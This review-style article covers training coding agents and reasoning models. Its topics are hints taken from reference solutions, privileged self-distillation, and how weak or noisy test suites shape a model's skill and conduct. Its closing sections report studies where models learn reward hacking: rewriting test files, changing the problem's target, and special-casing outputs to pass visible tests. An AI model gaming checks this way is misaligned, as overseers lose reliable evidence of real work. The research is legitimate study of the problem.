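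To address this gap, their training method rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely and penalises the difference between the reasoning the model writes when given the answer and the reasoning it writes without it. Reasoning that the model would almost never produce from the question alone therefore gets a large penalty. Trained this way, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, 5.6 points more than with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the answer only to compute the reward.

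## Hints and solution-aware teachers in training coding agents

Developers have a strong reason to use the reference solution when they write training data for repository tasks, because models often fail to solve these tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, never produced a passing patch for 70.2% of the SWE-Gym tasks. For GLM-5, the figure was 64.7%. More attempts help only a little. A single run of Qwen3-Coder solved about 29% of the tasks, and four runs together solved 34.3%.

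A developer can instead turn the real fix into hints or use it to steer the attempt, but the student model trained on the result will have to work without the fix.

### Hints extracted from the fix

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns code changes on GitHub into repository tasks in 11 programming languages. Its last stage produces training examples from tasks that strong models always fail:

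1. The system extracts important function signatures (names and arguments) from the real fix, along with a graph of which parts of the code depend on which.
2. An agent tries the task again with these hints in its instructions.
3. Another model rewrites the reasoning of the successful attempts to remove words connected with the hints, while keeping the path to the solution.

The hints raised the pass rate on these tasks from 0% to about 70%. The patches pass, and a keyword check finds nothing in the rewritten reasoning, but the agent still chose its commands with the hints in view. It may go straight to the right function without the search a programmer would need, and the rewritten reasoning no longer gives the true reason for going there. The researchers did not test whether the reasoning could have led to the fix without the hints.

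The researchers measured the effect of the hinted trajectories on a student model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on 5,016 trajectories from SWE-smith, solved 5 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains no Python. It solved 11 with 145 extra trajectories from 145 different issues, and 7 with 179 extra trajectories from only 44 issues. Such small differences could be partly chance. With a mixture that included 800 extra trajectories, it solved 20, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the hints may have contributed little. SWE-smith contains only Python, so any good examples in other languages might have helped. The researchers did not compare the hinted trajectories with the same number of unhinted ones.

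The system also uses hints in a safer way. If the tests require a name that the issue never mentions, the system permanently adds the signature to the task description, so the student sees the same hint as the agent that wrote the example.

### A short hint at the start

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, base each hint on a failed attempt:

1. The model attempts each SWE-Gym task without help.
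2. For each failure, an expert model reads the issue, the real fix and a shortened record of the attempt. It writes a hint of two or three sentences that may not mention the fix or the attempt.
3. The model tries again with the hint at the end of the issue, and receives no further help.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the successes from both steps, then repeat the process, for three rounds in all.

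They compared this with other ways of using an expert that can see the fix. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| None (score before the three rounds) | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Unaided successes only | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Expert takes over partway with a plan | 45.6% | 38.6% |
| Expert chooses among the model's proposed steps | 45.8% | 39.4% |
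| Same kind of hint, inserted partway | 47.2% | 41.0% |
| Hint at the start | 51.2% | 42.0% |

The expert, DeepSeek-V3, is worse at these tasks than the models in training, so they did not improve just by copying a stronger model. The number of examples doesn't explain the result either, since the two methods that used an expert plan or expert choices solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks. However, the advantage is much smaller for GLM-4.5-Air, and every score comes from the best of three checkpoints.

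Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the model writing the whole attempt itself, which keeps the training text close to what it would normally write. But the hint is still in the prompt, so the attempt may include choices the model would almost never make given only the issue.

In one of their examples, an issue in the data library pandas asks for a new argument called `suffixes`, but the hint says to call it `result_names` and gives its default values. Nobody could work out that name from the issue. If the tests use the new name, the hint makes the task fair, because a correct solution that used `suffixes` would otherwise fail. But a student trained on the attempt without the hint learns to disregard the name the user asked for. Neither the tests nor a search for words such as "hint" would flag the attempt.

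The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the reasoning in successful attempts, and it preferred the reasoning from their method to that from every other method. It judged soundness and coherence, which a good rationalisation can also have, so the comparison does not test for rationalisation.

### Choosing steps with the fix hidden

In P2T, the method from *From Patches to Trajectories*, the fix guides the attempt, but the model that writes nearly all of the text never sees it:

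1. One model reads the issue, the code and the fix. It lists the facts and intermediate results that the fix depends on, each with an action that would reveal it, such as opening a file.
2. A second model deletes any entry that describes the fix or that nobody would look for without knowing the fix. The median list has 18 entries.
3. A teacher that sees neither the fix nor the list writes two versions of the next ten steps.
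4. A curator model may rewrite one step in each version to point towards a fact on the list. It sees that fact but not the fix, and the teacher continues from the rewritten step.
5. The method picks the shortest version that uncovers enough facts, keeps the first half and repeats the process from there. A finished trajectory enters the training set only if its patch passes the tests.

Each rewritten step must also pass a groundedness check. A program checks that every file and function named in the step has already appeared in the attempt, and a judge model checks that the step's reasoning follows from what the attempt has shown so far. This is stricter than a keyword check because it can reject a correct statement made before the attempt has shown evidence for it.

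One task came from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. A function ignored its filter, and the real fix changed one line. The unaided teacher looked in the wrong part of the code, spent about 100 more steps there and broke an existing test. For P2T, the first model listed that the fix was to call a certain helper function, and the second deleted this as a leak. The models kept the fact that a neighbouring function used the helper. The curator inserted a step to view the neighbouring function at the point where the teacher had gone wrong. The teacher then found the helper and made the one-line fix.

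The curator chose that step because of the fix, but a programmer might well compare two similar functions without knowing the fix. A student can learn this habit, unlike guessing `result_names`.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training examples | 32B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Passing attempts from one round | 39.6% | 36.0% |
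| Passing attempts from four rounds | 43.2% | not reported |
| P2T, cut to the same number as one round | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| P2T without the groundedness check | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| P2T in full | 50.4% | 43.2% |

The four rounds took about 20% more computing time than P2T, so computing time does not explain P2T's higher score. With equal numbers of examples, P2T leads by only 2.8 and 1.6 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from having more examples, especially examples from tasks the unaided teacher fails.

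Removing the groundedness check lowered the larger student's score by 7.2 points and the smaller one's by 8.2, which left the smaller student slightly worse off than with the plain filter. The trajectories used without the check had also passed their tests, so this is good evidence that unsupported steps harm coding agents in a way that a test-based filter misses, as the penalty on rationalised maths and MBPP examples would suggest. The comparison is less direct than the maths and MBPP experiment, because removing the check also changes which steps the method selects.

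The researchers also asked whether the list of facts was a rationalisation of the fix. They gave different amounts of the list to two models that could not see the fix. With the issue alone, the models solved 29% and 35% of the tasks. With the facts they solved 65% and 61%, and with the full list, including a plan for the fix, 94% and 97%. The list is therefore useful, but a leaked answer would also raise the scores. The second test is more convincing because the models were given none of the facts. Attempts that happened to uncover the most facts succeeded 53% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% to 19% for those that uncovered the fewest.

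### A teacher that scores the student's text

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and a better-informed copy of the same model scores it. The copy has privileged information, which means information available to a teacher in training but not to the model in use. This is usually the reference solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe each round as follows:

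1. The student writes an attempt from the task alone.
2. The teacher reads the task, the solution and the student's text. At every position in that text, it gives a probability for each possible next token, but it writes nothing.
3. The algorithm compares these with the student's own probabilities at the same positions.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence along the student's text:

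loss = (1/*T*) Σₜ KL(teacherₜ ‖ studentₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the attempt and

KL(teacherₜ ‖ studentₜ) = Σᵥ teacherₜ(*v*) log [teacherₜ(*v*) / studentₜ(*v*)].

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to each token. The original method also caps how much each *v* can add to the sum, so that a few tokens do not dominate.

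Suppose the student has just written that a leap year is any year divisible by 4. A teacher with the reference solution may give "except" a higher probability as the next word than the student does, and the update then makes the student more likely to write it. GRPO would instead give every token in the attempt the same advantage.

The standard loss applies to both correct and incorrect attempts, without a test-based filter. A keyword check finds nothing because the student never sees the solution and so cannot quote it. However, the solution can still influence the student through the teacher's probabilities.

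### Why an informed teacher discourages doubt

The teacher's preference for a token the student wrote is

log [P(token | task, solution, text so far) / P(token | task, text so far)].

This is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely. It tends to be negative for words such as "wait" and "maybe", since a model that is given the solution has little need to express doubt. The student does need to, because its approach may be wrong and it may have to try another.

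*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-4B, which can write long reasoning before it answers. The researchers showed the teacher nothing extra, then the final answer, then a full solution. With each addition, the reasoning had fewer points where it might change direction. Self-correction words as a group also became less likely, and "but" fell the most. A version of the model that answers without long reasoning hardly changed. Robert and Qader report that privileged information can lower the scores of models with long reasoning by up to 17% (relative).

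A higher average score can also hide a loss of variety. In one study, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### How much of the solution to show

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions with shorter descriptions that named a strategy, suggested a way to look at the problem or gave only its type. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged the best scores on three maths competitions.

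| Teacher sees | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way to look at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The larger models did slightly better with an abstract description than with the full solution, but the smallest did not. The researchers had forbidden the descriptions to contain the answer, and a text search found no copies of it, but a model-assisted audit found that 1.4% of the descriptions gave away something equivalent. When a smaller model wrote the descriptions, the figure was 4.2%.

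These gains do not show how much the solution contributed. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, a teacher that was not given the solution. In their main experiment, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote direct answers during training, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode, the setting for long reasoning. They then tested the student in thinking mode.

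The teacher raised the student's score by 1.8 points without seeing a solution, by 3.1 points with a polished solution, and by 1.7 points with the answer to a different problem. Much of the benefit therefore came from the teacher's thinking mode. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution are not statistically reliable once the researchers correct for testing six kinds of reference. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a full solution with all its reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points midway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

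### Gains and losses side by side

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, turned off thinking mode for both models. Without a cap on the loss, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its informed teacher, and its reasoning shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500. With a cap, the models moved away from the teacher and wrote more. The table shows these results alongside those of the other two studies, but the sizes of the changes can't be compared between studies because the tests differ.

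| Study and model | Student's text in training | Teacher | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 8B | Direct answers | Thinking mode, full solution | +4.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B | Direct answers | Thinking mode, polished solution | +3.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B | Long reasoning | Thinking mode, polished solution | Loss |
| He and colleagues, 1.7B, no cap | Direct answers | Direct mode, full solution | −5.4 points |
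| He and colleagues, 8B, tight cap | Direct answers | Direct mode, full solution | +23.3 points |

Whether the teacher and student use the same mode could explain most of these results. In the first two rows, the teacher uses a thinking mode that the student does not, so the student can learn from that as well as from the solution. In the next two rows, both models use the same mode, the solution is the main difference between them, and the score falls. This cannot be the full explanation, since Robert and Qader report that privileged information helped some models without long reasoning. In the run with long reasoning, Zhang and colleagues also changed how much of the student's text the loss covered.

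The result in the last row depends on the cap. He et al. set it at 0.0000001, so low that the loss stops rewarding almost every token the teacher favours, and the rest of the loss pushes the student away from the teacher. Zhang et al. used a cap of 0.05, 500,000 times higher, so the reversal may not occur in their experiments.

When He and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-8B away from its teacher, it reached 73.8% on AIME 2024, and 71.5% when the teacher was given the solution to an unrelated problem. They conclude that the teacher controls how much the student thinks and does not pass on knowledge. Their conclusion is convincing for this reversed training, but much of the gain may come from ability the model already had, since Tian and colleagues measured 75.3% on the same test before any training, presumably with thinking mode on.

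Suppressed hesitation also does not fully explain the drops in performance. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged words of reconsideration both when training helped and when it hurt. Relaxing the training loss at those words barely changed how often the student used them. The missing words may result from a broader change in how the student searches for a solution.

### Self-distillation for repository tasks

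*SWE-Ladder* (2026) applies privileged self-distillation to finding, reproducing and patching repository bugs. This is attractive because reinforcement learning for coding agents mostly scores the whole attempt and gives little guidance on individual commands. But an agent's attempt is long and full of checks and changes of plan, so it resembles long reasoning more than a direct answer. The losses in maths are therefore a reason for caution, though they do not show that the same would happen with coding agents.

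A reference patch is also only one of several possible fixes. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) found that a teacher's scores for the same student text could change substantially depending on which of two correct solutions to a maths problem it was given. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over four partial views of each solution reduced this difference on 80.4% of 500 problems. A teacher shown a single patch could similarly discourage a student from a valid alternative that would pass every test.

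Showing the teacher the student's mistakes may avoid some of these problems. Robert and Qader describe a maths study in which the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This scored 5.3 points higher than showing the teacher the reference solution. For code, a related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), runs the student's program and shows the teacher the error messages.

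The review applies a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student could recover it from what it can observe when deployed. An error message usually meets this condition, because a coding agent can get the message by running the program. The name `result_names` fails the condition because nothing in the issue or the unfixed code would lead the agent to it.

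## What wrongly rewarded programs do to a model's skill

Reasoning written with the solution in view can make a model worse even when every program in its training set passes. Experiments have given mixed results on whether wrong programs that pass the tests do at least as much damage, as one would expect. In several, weak tests limited the model's skill, but in the most carefully controlled one there was almost no effect.

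In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 8,520 competition programming problems, with tests chosen to cover edge cases and extreme inputs. In a side experiment, they added problems from other open training sets, whose tests accept some wrong solutions, and benchmark accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect that the model learned to ignore rare cases or to write brute-force programs, which are too slow on large inputs.

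The paper shows this drop only as a training curve. The added problems may also have differed from the original ones in difficulty or subject, so weak tests may not explain the whole drop.

### The same problems with different tests

A cleaner experiment changed only the tests. He et al., who developed the HARDTESTGEN method for writing tests, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 competition problems. One run used tests from TACO, an older collection, and the other used tests written with HARDTESTGEN.

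They also tried rejection sampling on 4,989 problems for which the model had written both passing and failing programs. They built three training sets, each with one program per problem. The first set used failing programs, the second used passing programs, and the third used programs chosen at random. The table gives results on 105 other problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
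|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| GRPO with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO with HARDTESTGEN tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| SFT on failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| SFT on random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| SFT on passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |

In the GRPO runs, the better tests helped most when the model had ten attempts, with a gain of about eight problems. With one attempt, the gain was less than three problems. These figures come from one run with each set of tests.

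False positives may not account for the whole difference, because HARDTESTGEN's tests also rejected fewer correct programs than TACO's did. In a check on programs from another model, 61% of the programs that TACO's tests accepted were correct, compared with 79% for HARDTESTGEN's (averaged over four levels of difficulty). TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs, and HARDTESTGEN's rejected 8%.

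The results for SFT are harder to interpret. Even training on passing attempts lowered single-attempt success, so part of the loss came from the fine-tuning itself. The model trained on the random set did slightly worse than the one trained only on failing attempts, although the random set contained fewer wrong programs. That difference is little more than one problem and could be due to chance.

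Liu and colleagues, who pruned the Git histories of their training tasks, ran a similar comparison on repository tasks. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks. On 5,351 of them (30%), at least one wrong patch earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

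Before training, the model scored about 47% on SWE-bench Verified. After 200 training steps with the stronger tests, it scored 59.1%. Training with the original tests also improved it a good deal, but its score never rose above 55.5% in 350 steps.

During training, the run with weak tests looked better. By step 250, the model had passed all eight attempts in a group on 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% in the other run. The method drops a task from training once this happens, so false passes could also remove tasks the model had not learned. Most comparisons in the paper rest on a single run per setting, but in its other experiments, differences below about two points were within the normal variation between runs, so the 3.6-point gap is probably real.

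### A hundred tests instead of three

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main analysis and success criteria, fixing them before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about 105 generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then scored all the models with generated tests on 292 tasks outside the training set.

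The models trained with more tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 points ahead. That is well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for calling the weak tests harmless. Two other small models also stayed within this limit.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the generated tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and judged about 48% wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The original tests also raised the average training reward by 8.37 points, with almost no corresponding difference in skill.

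Zhang's explanation is that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made, without teaching it new ones. Three observations support this:

- The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests was about the same at the start of training as at the end.
- On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors, untrained models produced the same wrong outputs at least as often among their passing programs.
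- On the task with the most such errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one shortcut.

Runs of 800 steps with the two other models also showed no growth in the share of groups where every passing program was false. The evidence for one of these models is weak because the test would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

But the models in this experiment had little improvement to lose, since they gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other test tasks. The data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.75 points, which is more than a third of the average gain. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the weak tests reduced a gain of about 12 points by 3.6, just under a third. Zhang's result therefore doesn't rule out a proportionally equal loss.

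Models trained with the original tests finished 1.6 points behind on the 47 test tasks whose original tests were weak, which hints at such harm. But most of this difference came from five tasks, and one of the other two models showed the opposite pattern.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Some researchers study verifier errors by adding random errors to a reliable reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and reversed some of the test results. In their main experiment, each time a task came up, they made a new random choice, with probability *p*, to reverse the results for the entire group of attempts at it.

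With noise rates up to 20%, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without noise. At 30%, it lost about two points, and at 40% and above the loss was large. These estimates are rough because they come from only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

The formula for the advantage explains why the model can tolerate so much of this noise. Reversing all the results turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*. An attempt that stood above the group's average now stands equally far below it, so its advantage *A* becomes −*A*. Averaged over many encounters with the task, the advantage is

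(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

The advantage falls to 60% of its original size with 20% noise and to zero with 50% noise. At 20%, it still pushes the model in the right direction on average.

Noise within a group did more damage, because it can change which attempts look best. The table gives the final scores of Qwen3 8B with 10% noise.

| What the noise reverses together | Average share of tests passed |
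|---|---|
| (No noise) | 88.4% |
| All results for the whole group | 88.3% |
| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1% |
| All results for one attempt | 86.3% |
| Each result separately | 85.2% |

Some rows are based on only two runs. The noise never affected the penalty for answers without a proper code block, so part of the large gain over the untrained model, which scored 48.7%, may come from learning to finish and format answers.

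Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. A gap in a test suite is such a blind spot. The function `return year % 4 == 0` passes the three leap-year tests, so it earns the same reward as the correct rule in every round, and no later draw cancels the error.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to this situation. It replaced the tests with a judge model that read each program and predicted the results, so the judge's errors could depend on the program. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 70.4%, which then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge.

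### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. A systematic error depends on something in the answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. They used sums with several decimal numbers, because a program can check those answers exactly. With an accurate verifier, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%.

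Random errors mostly slowed this improvement, but systematic false positives did more harm. In figures that Gupta and Joshi cite, success was 85.6% with an accurate verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

The two words had different effects because the model learned different behaviour with each. It put "Certainly" at the start and then usually did the sum correctly, but with "python" it wrote some code and made up the output.

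Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two quantities. The first is how often the untrained model already shows the behaviour. The second, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage that attempts with this behaviour would get from an accurate verifier:

*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) Σ *A*\*(*y*), summed over the attempts *y* in *S*ₜ,

where *S*ₜ is the set of attempts that show behaviour *t* and *A*\* is the accurate advantage. Common behaviour with a negative *C* makes success collapse. Behaviour with a positive *C* usually makes it level off too early. Rare behaviour with a negative *C* tends to disappear before it does any harm.

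The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will do. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. When the researchers limited these to wrong answers on one side of the correct one, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained model did worse. The model probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

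The difference between random and persistent errors explains why Plesner and colleagues' result is compatible with the harm from weak tests. It does not explain Zhang's result, because the gaps in MBPP's tests were persistent too. Gupta and Joshi argue that the effect of an error depends on whether the model can exploit it, and they class the MBPP gaps as errors it could not exploit.

One likely reason is that each gap in the MBPP tests was specific to one task, so a mistake that passed one task's tests usually earned nothing on others. In the arithmetic experiment, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so the model could learn one habit and use it everywhere.

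Competition problems probably fall in between. A brute-force program can pass small tests on many different problems, so a model could learn to write one habitually. He and colleagues found that 30% of the wrong programs from three models failed because they were too slow. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggested explanation for the sudden drop they observed, but neither group checked whether slow programs became more common during training.

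### How often the model finds a gap

Three experiments kept the tasks the same and changed only the tests. The stronger tests helped most where gaps were most common.

| Study | Model size | Tasks | Training steps | How common the gaps were | Advantage of stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1.5 billion | Short Python functions | 400 | 77 of 250 tasks | 0.2 points |
| He and colleagues | 4 billion | Competition problems | Up to 100 | 39% of accepted programs wrong, in a check on another model | 2.5 points |
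| Liu and colleagues | 4 billion | Repository bugs | 200 to 350 | Every task | At least 3.6 points |

Liu and colleagues chose their 4,889 tasks because a wrong patch could pass the tests. Only 30% of the tasks in their full collection had this problem, so stronger tests would probably help less across the full collection. On MBPP, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for the 77 weak tasks failed the generated tests, compared with only 2.1% for the other tasks. The model therefore spent most of its training on tasks with reliable rewards.

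The tasks also get harder from the first row to the last, and the two larger models are from a newer family, so three experiments cannot separate these effects. A stronger model may find more gaps, but it may also solve more tasks correctly and rely on them less.

Longer training might also worsen the harm, since the drop that Chen and colleagues saw came midway through their run. On MBPP, however, doubling the training steps made no visible difference. Training length probably matters mainly when the tests reward a habit that works on many tasks.

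The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model with imperfect rewards. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### When tests reject correct programs

False negatives distort training too, because GRPO makes a correct program less likely when the tests reject it but accept another in its group.

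Chen and colleagues tested this by adding problems whose tests they could not confirm, or whose official solution failed its own tests. Accuracy stopped improving early and stayed below that of the normal run. They suggest that the model stopped using correct algorithms after these failed the faulty tests, and then lacked them for similar problems. They report this result, too, only as a curve.

A model can sometimes avoid a false negative by changing how it presents an answer. In the arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model learned to fool the language detector by repeating words. Both then improved at the sums, though later than usual. A coding model can't avoid a false negative this way if the tests require a function name that the issue never mentions.

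To compare the two kinds of error, Gupta and Joshi use a measure of how well a verifier separates right from wrong answers:

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

In an experiment with random errors on coding tasks, Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers with the same *J* of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives, and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives. Both kinds of error lowered the score considerably, and false positives did slightly more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths study in which correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

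Liu and colleagues audited repository tests and found that those for 17.6% of tasks were too strict and could reject a valid patch that differed from the reference solution. They also trained one model on 7,500 tasks that passed the audit and another on 7,500 that failed it. The first model did better at all five checkpoints.

The tasks that failed the audit included both weak and overly strict tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate false negatives. But by step 250, the model had passed all eight attempts on only 23.8% of these tasks, compared with 35.3% of those that passed the audit. Weak tests should have raised the share, as they did in the other experiment, so the lower figure suggests that strict tests or unclear issues made many of the failed tasks very hard to pass.

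Adding tests can create false negatives. Some of MBPP+'s generated tests rejected correct programs, so the models that Zhang trained with them also received some wrong rewards. This may have hidden part of the benefit of catching more wrong programs.

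## What wrongly rewarded programs do to a model's conduct

A model that earns rewards for wrong programs may also learn to cheat, even on tasks it could have solved honestly. Khalifa and colleagues studied this in Countdown-Code, where a model can pass by editing the test or the arithmetic problem instead of solving it.

### A habit from 1.2% of the examples

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on o4-mini's 15,599 passing attempts, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were hacks. They then trained each model with GRPO on 4,000 new problems, rewarding passes and correct formatting. They used the true reward, which requires a real solution, only to measure hacking. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on all eight models without fine-tuning them first.

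Without the fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began reinforcement learning with almost no hacks but hacked in over 96% of attempts by the final evaluation. Three other models hacked much less, with Llama-3.1-8B staying near zero and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B staying below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that differences in the models' earlier training explain this, but they did not test it.

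The advantage formula can turn a rare hack into a model's main behaviour. A hack that makes the test return "True" always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only if the arithmetic is right. Suppose a group of eight contains one hack, two correct expressions and five wrong ones. The hack and the two correct attempts each get an advantage of about 1.29, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.77. The seven honest attempts average −0.18, so on balance the update favours hacking over trying to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B solved fewer problems honestly as their hacking increased.

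Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular hack from the examples. It rewrote the test file in nearly all its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it tried three expressions, settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to 175.

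Countdown-Code makes cheating unusually easy. The prompt contains the whole test, an instruction to return both files, and a statement that only a passing test earns the reward. A model in a well-protected sandbox would have far fewer chances to use the same hack.

### How many hacks it takes

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data. They built sets of 2,000 examples, replacing honest attempts with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of each set. The table shows roughly where the hacking rate levelled off during the reinforcement learning that followed.

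| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45% to 52% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, a higher share of hacks only made the habit appear sooner. It had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the full dataset, even though that dataset contained about 190 hacks and the 5% set contains only 100. So the share of hacks seems to matter more than the number. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on data poisoning, which found that a fixed number of bad examples is enough regardless of the dataset's size.

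The result for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to interpret. Without fine-tuning, this model ended up hacking in about 60% of its attempts, compared with 19% after training on data with 5% hacks. The 1,900 honest examples may have helped it more than the 100 hacks harmed it, since a model that can solve the problem has less to gain from cheating. The comparison did not include a training set without hacks, which would have tested this directly.

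### Special-casing on other coding tasks

To see whether the habit carried over, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models the short Python tasks in HumanEval. The models could see up to three tests per task but not the rest. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, examined the programs that passed the visible tests and flagged those that copied answers from the tests or hard-coded answers to satisfy them. Programs that passed because of an ordinary mistake did not count as hacks.

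The judge flagged 4% of the passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, and 41% afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3% after fine-tuning but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. One of its programs returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else, because the visible tests contained only those two lists. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the three models' rates ended between 10% and 14%.

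The models had learned to rewrite a test or change a problem, but on HumanEval they special-cased instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models acquired a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one trick. But the HumanEval tasks kept the two-file format and much of the original prompt, including the statement that only a passing test earns the reward, so the experiment is better evidence that the tendency transfers to new problems than to new situations. The judge is also imperfect, though it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of the HumanEval programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote after training and 86% of those by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so most of the increase is probably real.

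### Removing the hacks, forbidding them or permitting them

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies for reward hacking on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed the hacks from the 15,599 examples before fine-tuning, the model hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy. Lowering the reward for detected hacks also worked without damaging the model's arithmetic.

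Forbidding the hacks worked less well. A mild instruction not to change the test file reduced hacking, but honest success levelled off near 40%. With a stricter instruction, which said that any trick would invalidate the solution, the model stopped cheating but did not learn to solve the problems, and honest success fell to zero.

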